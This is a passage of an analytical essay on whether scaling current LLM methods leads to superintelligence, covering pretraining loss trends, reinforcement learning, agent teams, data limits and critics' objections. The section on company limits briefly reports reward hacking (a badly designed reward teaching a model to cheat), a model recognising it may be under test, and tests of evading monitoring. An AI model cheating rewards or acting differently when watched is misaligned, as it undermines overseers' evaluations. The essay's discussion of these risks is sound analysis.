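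Pachocki gives the losses as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.3. The log-perplexity is the average of these losses over every token in the test text. OpenAI's test text was code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

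overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70. The typical (geometric mean) probability a model assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76, and would reach about 50% in that range.

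Most of the improvement since GPT-4 is very recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes the 13 models OpenAI had listed for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is at 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model from the same month is at 0.732. If the 2026 rate continued, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would take roughly a year and a half, and reaching 0.68 roughly two and a half years. The 2026 rate is based on less than a year of models, so relying on it for long forecasts would be unwise.

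### New ideas or more scale?

The 2026 improvement is strong evidence that scaling is enough if OpenAI got it by running the old method on more chips, but it supports the opposite view if it came from a new idea. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so it can't show which of these happened. Raschka says he would love to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much the models had improved for a given amount of computation.

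Brockman described GPT-5.5, an earlier 2026 model, as the result of two years of research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) bases an explanation of the whole acceleration on similar remarks. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problems, applied two years of "mundane" research all at once and quickly scaled up to use the compute it had accumulated. This fits the dates well, but gw offers it only as a baseline that other explanations should have to beat.

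Anthropic's figures point more clearly to better methods. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own losses. They also fell faster in 2026, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports in Chinese. Three Claude models from June 2024 to February 2025 all stood at 0.279. Fable 5.2 reached 0.237 and an unreleased model from November reached 0.225. (These levels aren't comparable with OpenAI's, since the two companies don't use the same test text.)

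Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far less. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at around 2 × 10^25. Those Claude models therefore used at most about five times as much compute as GPT-4 and are far more capable. Kaplan concludes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that earlier in the field's history, more compute contributed more than better algorithms did.

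The simplest version of the case, that companies only have to add compute and data, is therefore hard to defend for 2026. A broader version, that scaling and ordinary research together are enough, has held up well. Raschka's example of this research is working out how much code to put in the training data, which nobody would call a breakthrough. One of the companies may have found something bigger and kept it secret, in which case present methods already include it. But a breakthrough in 2026 would also make it more plausible that the next stage needs one.

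Pachocki thinks that many fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive in quick succession as soon as 2027, with AI helping to find them. Anyone who relies on that forecast is arguing that breakthroughs will come soon, rather than that AI doesn't need them.

### From lower error to new abilities

A model that predicts text well must have learned something about what the text describes. Knowing what a working computer program does, for instance, helps a model predict its last line. Models learn easy patterns such as spelling and grammar first, and further gains have to come from harder skills, such as following a proof. This is the theory behind the second premise, and OpenAI's record fits it. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the abilities that appeared as loss fell: fluent conversation, later expert-level cybersecurity, and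 most recently solutions to open problems in mathematics.

But nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected on the day of Pachocki's post (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Developers can predict the loss of their next model reasonably well, but they have to build the model to learn what it can do. So even with a perfect forecast of loss, we wouldn't know whether superintelligence comes at 0.6, at 0.4 or at no achievable level.

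Loss is also a poor guide when models differ in their later training. 机器之心 gives these scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gap came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

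A given drop in loss also has no fixed value. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares prediction error in AI to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. The ECI has a similar weakness because its scale depends on modeling assumptions. In 2026, loss fell several times faster than before, but METR found no comparable acceleration in the ECI. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output, which would affect benchmark scores but not loss.

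Some of the disagreement may come from the loss figures themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data to test on, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. The newer models also divide text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the loss figures could understate the progress made between 2023 and 2025.

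Ord also objects that OpenAI tested its models on code, while developers have been training newer models more heavily on code. Ivanov's test of publicly available models, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, makes that less worrying. Ivanov measured their losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the losses were closely correlated, so models that predicted code better generally predicted other text better too.

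### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, whether the text is brilliant or mediocre. Reinforcement learning then trains it to get things right. For a mathematics problem, it works roughly like this:

1. The model writes many attempts at a solution, including its reasoning.
2. A program checks the final answers.
3. The developer's software adjusts the model's parameters to make the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely.
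4. The process repeats over a huge number of problems.

According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge and later training lets it access that knowledge. The software around the model lets it apply what it knows by giving it tools and files.

A trained model can then use more or less inference compute on each problem. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen has several reasoning settings. In a drawing test by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), it wrote 5,311 tokens at one setting and 31,477 at the next, about six times as many. A longer answer lets the model try an approach, detect a mistake and start again.

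Developers can also run many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, and a checker can recognize a correct solution. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

Real attempts aren't fully independent, because the same model tends to repeat the same mistakes. If the model has no chance of solving a problem, a million attempts won't help. Even when one attempt succeeds, finding it among the failures requires a reliable checker.

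These methods have already kept AI improving through a period when pretraining barely did. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. Supporters can say this shows that pretraining doesn't have to improve all the time, while critics can reply that scaling the old method had stopped producing gains, at least at OpenAI, and that further progress took a fairly new idea. But if gw is right that OpenAI had simply failed to scale up its pretraining, the slowdown isn't evidence that pretraining had reached a limit.

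It's unclear how much reinforcement learning speeds up progress in the long run. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several kinds of trend line on four measures of ability. On three of them, the best-fitting trend jumped when reasoning models arrived, and those models then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But those three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. The fourth, which allows models five attempts at submitting code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

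The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. This fits the idea that each company moved to a faster but steady pace when it began large-scale reinforcement learning. It fits less well with the expectation of repeated accelerations.

The main objection to the third premise is that training requires a way to check the model's work, and much of the work a superintelligence would have to do well has no quick test of success. For example, a company that adopts a bad strategy may not find out for years. Developers can use another model to grade such work, but then the quality of the training depends on the grader's judgment.

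### Teams of agents

Another way to use more inference compute is to run a team of agents, like Altman's swarms. The agents divide up the problem or try competing approaches. 1,000 agents can explore 1,000 approaches in the time one agent takes to explore one. A team also gets around the limit on how much text a model can handle at once, because no agent has to keep the whole project in view.

The most famous result so far is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published on 8 September 2026. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which mathematicians chose in 2000 as some of the hardest in the field. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", giving infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).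 A single agent running nonstop would need about a century to work that many hours.

OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disagree about how much of the idea came from the agents. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the result is better evidence that teams of agents can carry out an extremely difficult plan than that they can devise one.

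A smaller result from May 2026 needed far less compute. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For decades, most mathematicians believed that points arranged much like a square grid were close to the best possible. A general-purpose OpenAI model found a family of better arrangements using algebraic number theory. The work reportedly took less than 32 hours and less than $1,000 of compute, according to Pure Signal AI Intelligence (2026).

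Both results count strongly against the idea that LLMs can only repeat what people have written. They also suit the current methods unusually well. A proof is either valid or invalid, so thousands of agents can fail harmlessly as long as one succeeds. When the goal is less clear-cut, large teams of agents can still get stuck on trivial details. Willison quotes a reviewer who asked GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new level for a video game. The model managed its helper agents well for two hours, then stopped to ask which of two obscurely named video files one of the helpers should write to.

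### Whether the inputs can keep growing

Data may run short first. In the Chinchilla example, each hundredfold increase in compute needs ten times as much text, so the requirement rises from 1.4 trillion tokens to 14 trillion, then 140 trillion, then 1,400 trillion. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is around 300 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower. With 300 trillion tokens, the original Chinchilla fit predicts a loss of about 1.73 even for an infinitely large model, not far below the 1.75 in the example.

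Developers can get around this by training on the same text more than once, using images and video, or having models write new training text. Reinforcement learning depends more on problems with checkable answers than on human prose. But a model that trains on its own writing can learn to repeat its mistakes, so synthetic data works best where developers can filter out the errors, which again favors mathematics and programming.

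Compute can keep growing, but not indefinitely at the recent pace. If the compute used for the largest training runs keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, it will increase a hundredfold in about three years. If chips got no cheaper, a company that started with a $1 billion run would need $100 billion for a run after one such increase and $10 trillion after two. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would help, but power and money would eventually become serious limits.

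Kaplan's evidence suggests that a limit on the size of training runs may not stop progress by itself. He thinks a developer could remain among the leaders without any single training run above 10^26 calculations. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, the case for present methods relies less on scaling and more on steady research improvements, and no formula like Chinchilla's predicts how long those will last.

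### Limits the companies might set themselves

Developers could also choose to stop increasing the inputs. Pachocki's post sets out the limits that Altman has backed, which are based partly on perplexity and which developers would promise not to cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) says Pachocki worries that AI-driven advances in training could outpace work on safety. Before going further, developers might need a successor to the current monitoring of a model's written reasoning. They would also agree on common tests and on ways to check one another's safety claims.

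Anthropic agrees that companies may need to slow down. According to 机器之心, it announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks. But Kaplan thinks loss would be a bad basis for a binding limit. A limit set between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

A company could also raise its measured loss without making its products worse, for instance by changing the final stage of pretraining. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that gives the letter Z zero probability, and so never writes it, has infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

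Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining behaved somewhat better, although the best-behaved model was also the most likely to identify its situation as a possible test. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with measures of finished models' abilities, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and the share of AI research that AI does.

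If pretraining loss stopped falling, AI progress would probably slow but not stop. Ivanov compared 19 publicly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the ECI score rose by about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best public models overall. If the leading companies' private models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov considers far from certain, progress would continue at about half its present speed through other improvements, without better pretraining.

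## The case that a new idea is needed

Most critics of scaling accept that LLMs will keep getting better. But they think LLMs will still lack some ability that a superintelligence must have, and that only a new idea will supply it. The missing abilities they name most often are continual learning, learning from few examples, modeling the physical world, generalizing reliably, and judging which problems matter.

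### Continual learning

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. A new employee who gets a report wrong in March will usually do better in April. An LLM's parameters don't change as people use it, so it carries nothing over from March to April unless its software saves a record.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award, considers this a basic flaw. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that LLMs are a dead end because they learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an animal predicts what will happen, acts, and learns from the result. Sutton wants AI agents that have goals and learn as animals do throughout their lives, with no separate training stage.

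Supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods that exploit growing compute eventually beat those that rely on human knowledge. Sutton applies the same argument to LLMs. Because they depend on an enormous stock of human writing, he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them as well.

Reasoning models already learn by trial and reward, but only during training and on tasks the developer chose. Once people are using a model, it mostly has to rely on notes and on the text in its context window. A model with a million-token window, producing 50 tokens a second, would fill it in about five and a half hours. Its software would then have to delete or summarize some of the text.

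Neural networks tend to lose old skills when developers keep training them on new experience, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To measure it, researchers usually train a network on task A, then on task B, and then test it on A again. A drop from 90% to 60% on A counts as 30 points of forgetting. Mixing old examples in with the new ones helps a lot. This is practical when a company updates one model for everybody, but much less so when each of a million customers wants the model to learn something different.

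Long runs by AI agents give some idea of how well notes and chat history work as a substitute. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) studied agents that spent up to several days on research and engineering problems. Separate runs of the same agent often got stuck at very different scores, and extra compute didn't close the gap, because each run kept exploring a narrow set of similar solutions. Papailiopoulos then split an agent from time to time into several copies that kept the files but started with an empty chat, and continued the run from whichever copy scored best. With equal compute, the average score across 13 tasks was 66% higher than for single runs and 44% higher than for the best of several separate runs.

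If agents learned from their history as people do, wiping the chat should make them perform worse. Some of the gain must come from choosing the best copy, so the result doesn't prove that a long history does harm. It also shows how much a simple trick can help, which counts against the view that the problem needs a deep new idea.

### Learning from few examples

By some estimates, a child hears around 100 million words by age 13. Chinchilla, a small and old model by current standards, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than 10,000 times as much. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the startup Safe Superintelligence, thinks this difference points to something fundamental.

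In a November 2025 interview, also with Patel, Sutskever divided recent AI into an age of research up to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He said the field was now returning to research, but with much bigger computers. His main complaint was that models generalize far worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, but has a less impressive career than a classmate who practiced for 100 hours and had more natural ability. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. His company has far less compute than OpenAI or Google, so it would benefit if ideas mattered more than scale.

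A model might need a huge amount of data to become competent and still learn new things quickly once it is trained. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, measures how quickly a trained model learns. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In March 2026, the foundation reported that people could solve all the games, while leading models scored below 1%.

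By early October, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's Greg Kamradt said the model had used moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That makes it hard to argue that LLMs can't learn quickly in unfamiliar settings, at least when those settings are small games.

The cause of the jump is less clear. According to the AI software company MindStudio, Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, and OpenAI's chart compared it with older models that had run under less favorable conditions. The newsletter Latent Space describes Astra as "lightly looped". In a looped model, data passes through some layers more than once, which allows more calculation without more parameters. Either change could have helped, and neither sounds like a new theory of learning. The foundation also warned that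 a near-perfect score isn't proof of general intelligence.

None of this makes the original training more efficient. A common defense is that evolution did much of the training for people, who are born with brains suited to learning. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us. Another defense is that efficiency matters less for a machine, because a company has to train a model only once and can then run millions of copies. That argument holds as long as there is enough data. Sutskever's objection is harder to answer for skills with few written examples and no automatic way to check the answers.

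### A model of the physical world

A world model is an AI system that predicts what will happen next in its surroundings, including the effects of its own actions. Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, left Meta to build world models at his startup AMI Labs. He was still calling LLMs a dead end in July 2026, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

In Seoul on 12 October 2026, Yann LeCun said the next breakthrough in AI would come from world models. He pointed out that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without any training, or a car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions, whereas any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice. IT之家's Chinese-language article *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he accepts that LLMs are very good at programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences. He thinks most information in the real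 world is much harder to predict than language.

IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), from late November, has him arguing that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. LeCun has long supported this view with a comparison between an LLM's training text and what a four-year-old has seen:

Text: 30 trillion tokens × about 3 bytes ≈ 10^14 bytes
Vision: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes per second ≈ 10^14 bytes

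A small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as an LLM gets from most of the useful text on the internet. But much of what we see is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth become just as intelligent without it. Leading models also now train on images and video as well as text. If missing data were the whole problem, developers could add more video, which would be scaling rather than a new idea.

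LeCun's case for a new idea depends more on what the model should predict. A system that tries to predict every pixel of a video wastes computation on unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. His joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) ignores such details and predicts an abstract summary of the next scene. Meta released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025, while LeCun still worked there. It was trained on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it succeeded in 65–80% of attempts to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in new surroundings. That was impressive for so little robot data, though the tasks were simple.

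Researchers can also test physical understanding without a robot. They show a model two videos, one of them impossible (for example, a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out), and ask which one could happen. When Meta published a test like this in 2025, people got nearly everything right and leading models did little better than guessing. Those models are now more than a year out of date.

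LeCun's driving example is a very demanding test. The teenager has had 16 years of practice at seeing and moving, and Waymo's taxis already carry passengers in several American cities without a driver. A superintelligence also might not need to drive, since the usual definitions concern intellectual work. A system could be far better than people at mathematics, law and programming without being able to load a dishwasher. Physical understanding would matter more for designing machines and laboratory experiments, which a superintelligence would presumably have to do.

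### Reliable generalization

A system generalizes reliably if it does as well on cases that differ from its training as on cases that resemble it. Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks don't generalize reliably. In an early demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it failed to copy the final 1. A person who sees a few examples works out the rule "repeat the input" and can apply it to anything.

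Marcus proposes combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which are explicit rules that a computer applies to any value, as a calculator does. Today's LLMs can easily copy odd numbers, but he thinks they have become more reliable mostly because their training covers more cases, so they will still fail on cases that are truly new. He was still calling for new architectures in March 2026.

Reliability is especially important in long tasks. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 99.9% reliability per step, it is about 90%. In practice, agents can check their work and fix some mistakes, but only the ones they notice.

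A new video game can test whether a model can handle something its training didn't cover. Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game about building a deck of cards, and its sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months, leading models went from struggling to beat the original to winning more than 90% of games at its basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games in the original and 35% in the sequel, compared with estimates of 85% and 95% for top human players. Astra came closer to top players in the sequel, when it should have fallen further behind if it had mainly been relying on what people had written about the original. However, the two games have a lot in common.

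Models do much worse on varied professional work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results from the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or animations, at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard when the index came out. Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about twice the score of Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8, partly because of better software around the model. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best model scored only 12% on their test of difficult work in fields such as chip design, law and biology.

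A low score on a new test is weak evidence of a permanent limit, because designers choose tasks that current models fail. ARC-AGI-3 scores were much lower than 12% in March. But the Remote Labor Index consists of projects that clients pay for, and an agent that fails five out of six of them is still a long way from replacing the people who do them.

The failures are also changing. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" AGI, which he defines as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He says its gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer about simple errors or made-up facts. Marcus's rules would help most with the simple errors.

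LLMs also use symbolic methods. They write and run programs, and they can use software that checks mathematical proofs. Marcus has presented such combinations as vindicating his approach, while others see them as ordinary tool use. He may deserve some of the credit, but these tools are already part of current methods, so they don't show that another breakthrough is necessary.

### Judgment about which problems matter

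Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at an Axios event in December 2025 that developers must push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key part of AGI and could be all of it. But he guessed that AGI would also take one or two more big breakthroughs.

He thinks today's AI lacks some abilities, including real scientific invention. He has suggested training a model only on what physicists knew before Albert Einstein published general relativity, to see whether it comes up with the theory. He has also asked whether an AI could invent a game as good as Go, rather than just play Go well. Both tests require the system to find a worthwhile question by itself. A company could run a version of the Einstein test, but there may not be enough text from before 1915 to train a strong model.

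In a more modest test, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was a method that researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch adjusted for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved nothing. As they struggled, both reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by luck. Newer models that had apparently memorized the published method also fell short of it, so the trouble was both in coming up with an idea and in carrying it out.

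A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) reports that 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing one another's work. The agents were good at finding errors, and in the first laboratory 20 of 62 publicly corrected their own claims before publication. But the agents had few new ideas. People had chosen the research topics, so the experiment is better evidence of what agents do with a topic than of whether they can pick a good one.

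Developers may be able to train this kind of judgment. A large AI company has records of thousands of past experiments and could reward a model for predicting which ones would succeed. Training a model to recognize questions that will matter in 20 years would be harder, because nobody can grade the answers yet.

### Epoch's test of its own work

The tests in which no model met Epoch's standard for its own employees required several of these abilities together. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got roughly the background information a new hire would get, its own workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help. Epoch then checked the work against a list of what it would expect from an employee. Hong and colleagues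 report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the items.

In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center but fell short of the employee standard. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to improve by judging its own work.

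A model that scores 65% isn't necessarily two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because the items it misses may be the hardest ones. Epoch would have sent back the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it.

Still, the gap between the two leading models is a problem for the view that LLMs lack something fundamental. Both are LLMs, and they're roughly level on Epoch's general index, so a limit of LLMs as such can't explain why Astra is 17 points behind. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic also gained 17 points with a single new release. Further releases could gain the remaining 18 points, or some of those points could depend on something that no release will fix.

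We also can't easily tell from the test which ability is missing. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart, for instance, could reflect poor visual judgment or trouble learning from examples. And because each model had only one attempt, Epoch didn't measure continual learning. A new hire whose first chart was cluttered would probably make a cleaner one by the tenth.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

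In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. In it, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Someone who expected a series of small improvements to be enough could have given the same answer, so the result doesn't show that experts think AI needs a breakthrough, though people often cite it as evidence of that. The survey also predates every 2026 result in this debate, and reasoning models had been available for only a few months when the panel reported.

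The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The superforecasters earned that title through accurate predictions in earlier competitions, mostly about geopolitics (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Panelists answered the survey for the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) between 20 April and 11 May. They estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it did.

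The definition of AGI required a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. That is well above what most people mean by AGI, though short of superintelligence. The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall chance of 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

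These answers are about when AGI will arrive, so they don't settle whether it needs a new idea. A forecaster could choose 2050 because they think the idea will take 20 years to find, or because they expect scaling to be slow and expensive.

The panel also seems to have underestimated short-term progress. It forecast METR's "80% time horizon", the length of software task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Experts didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030. If the horizon doubled every six months from the May figure, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

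The panel answered before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which might have led it to give earlier dates. It also answered before Epoch's tests of office work and of inventing a training technique, which might have led it to give later ones.

Other forecasters have changed direction more than once. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) found that during 2025, only one of the people it tracked, Benjamin Todd, moved his predicted date for AGI earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who updated their prediction moved it earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also moved its dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

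The best-known critics have been more consistent. LeCun's opinion is much the same, though he now has a new company. He was calling LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI in February 2023, as the Hermiston Herald reported. Sutskever, once a leading believer in scaling, has changed his view the most, but by December 2024 he was already telling a conference that pretraining as we know it would end. Marcus says Hassabis is "no longer on board" with scaling, which is misleading because Hassabis says scaling might be all that AGI needs, even if he wouldn't bet on it.

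### From a missing ability to a missing idea

The critics point to an ability that models lack and conclude that a new idea is needed. This argument holds only if superintelligence requires that ability and neither scaling nor ordinary research will supply it or a way around it. Several past arguments of this kind have failed.

In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test based on sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." To know that "it" means the trophy, a reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases. Levesque hoped a machine couldn't pass without real background knowledge and reasoning. By 2019, language models got about 90% right after larger-scale training and some practice on similar sentences. Researchers made harder versions, partly because they suspected models were exploiting accidental clues, and later models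 did well on those too.

Learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt was once a research field with its own methods. GPT-3 could do it in 2020, mainly because it was much larger than earlier models. Two years later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised a model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Many people had taken the low score as evidence that LLMs couldn't reason.

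LeCun made a similar mistake in January 2022. He said on Lex Fridman's podcast that an object on a table obviously moves when you push the table, but that no text explains this and even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within a year or so, chatbots could answer questions about this. He could fairly respond that describing what happens to a cup on a table is much easier than catching one as it falls off.

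Skeptics are sometimes right that an approach needs replacing, and the Cyc project is one example. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing down what everybody knows as explicit rules. Its staff wrote millions of rules over several decades, but never succeeded in giving computers common sense. LLMs, which learn from text instead of from handwritten rules, eventually did much of what Lenat had hoped for. The older language models that the transformer replaced may be a second example.

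A missing ability isn't enough to show that AI needs a breakthrough. Past successes are also limited evidence against needing one, because people tend to remember confident predictions that turned out to be wrong, and the abilities that models gained first were probably the easiest. A more useful test is whether an ability improves as models do. Models have become far better at learning the rules of an unfamiliar game, and they have improved at freelance work from a very low level. Scientific judgment is harder to measure, and there are too few comparable results to show a trend.

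Continual learning is probably the best candidate for a missing idea, because releasing a better model doesn't give it the ability to learn on the job. But better notes, frequent retraining or a small set of extra parameters for each customer might be enough without one. A company could test this by giving an agent the same job for six months without updating the underlying model. If its work was no better in the sixth month than in the first week, even with unlimited notes and regular feedback, Sutton's argument would look much stronger.

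## Where breakthroughs in AI come from, and whether AI can make them

If superintelligence needs a new idea, such as a way for models to keep learning on the job, that would hold AI back only until someone found the idea. Twenty years passed between the LSTM and the transformer, but people did all the research then, and AI now does part of it. How much AI can shorten the wait for a new idea depends partly on whether progress comes from a few large ideas or many small ones.

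### Measuring progress in algorithms

The usual measure of algorithmic efficiency is how much compute it takes to reach the same result in different years. If this year's method reaches a given loss with half the calculations that last year's needed, algorithms have become twice as efficient. Faster or cheaper chips don't affect this measure, because it is based on the number of calculations, not hours or dollars.

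Anson Ho and colleagues produced the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 200 results that language models had achieved between 2012 and 2023 on two standard collections of text, then fitted scaling laws that allowed efficiency to improve over time. The compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months means that efficiency grows each year by a factor of

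2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8.

This is an average over a decade. It would look the same whether researchers had made hundreds of small improvements or one enormous one.

### How much came from the transformer

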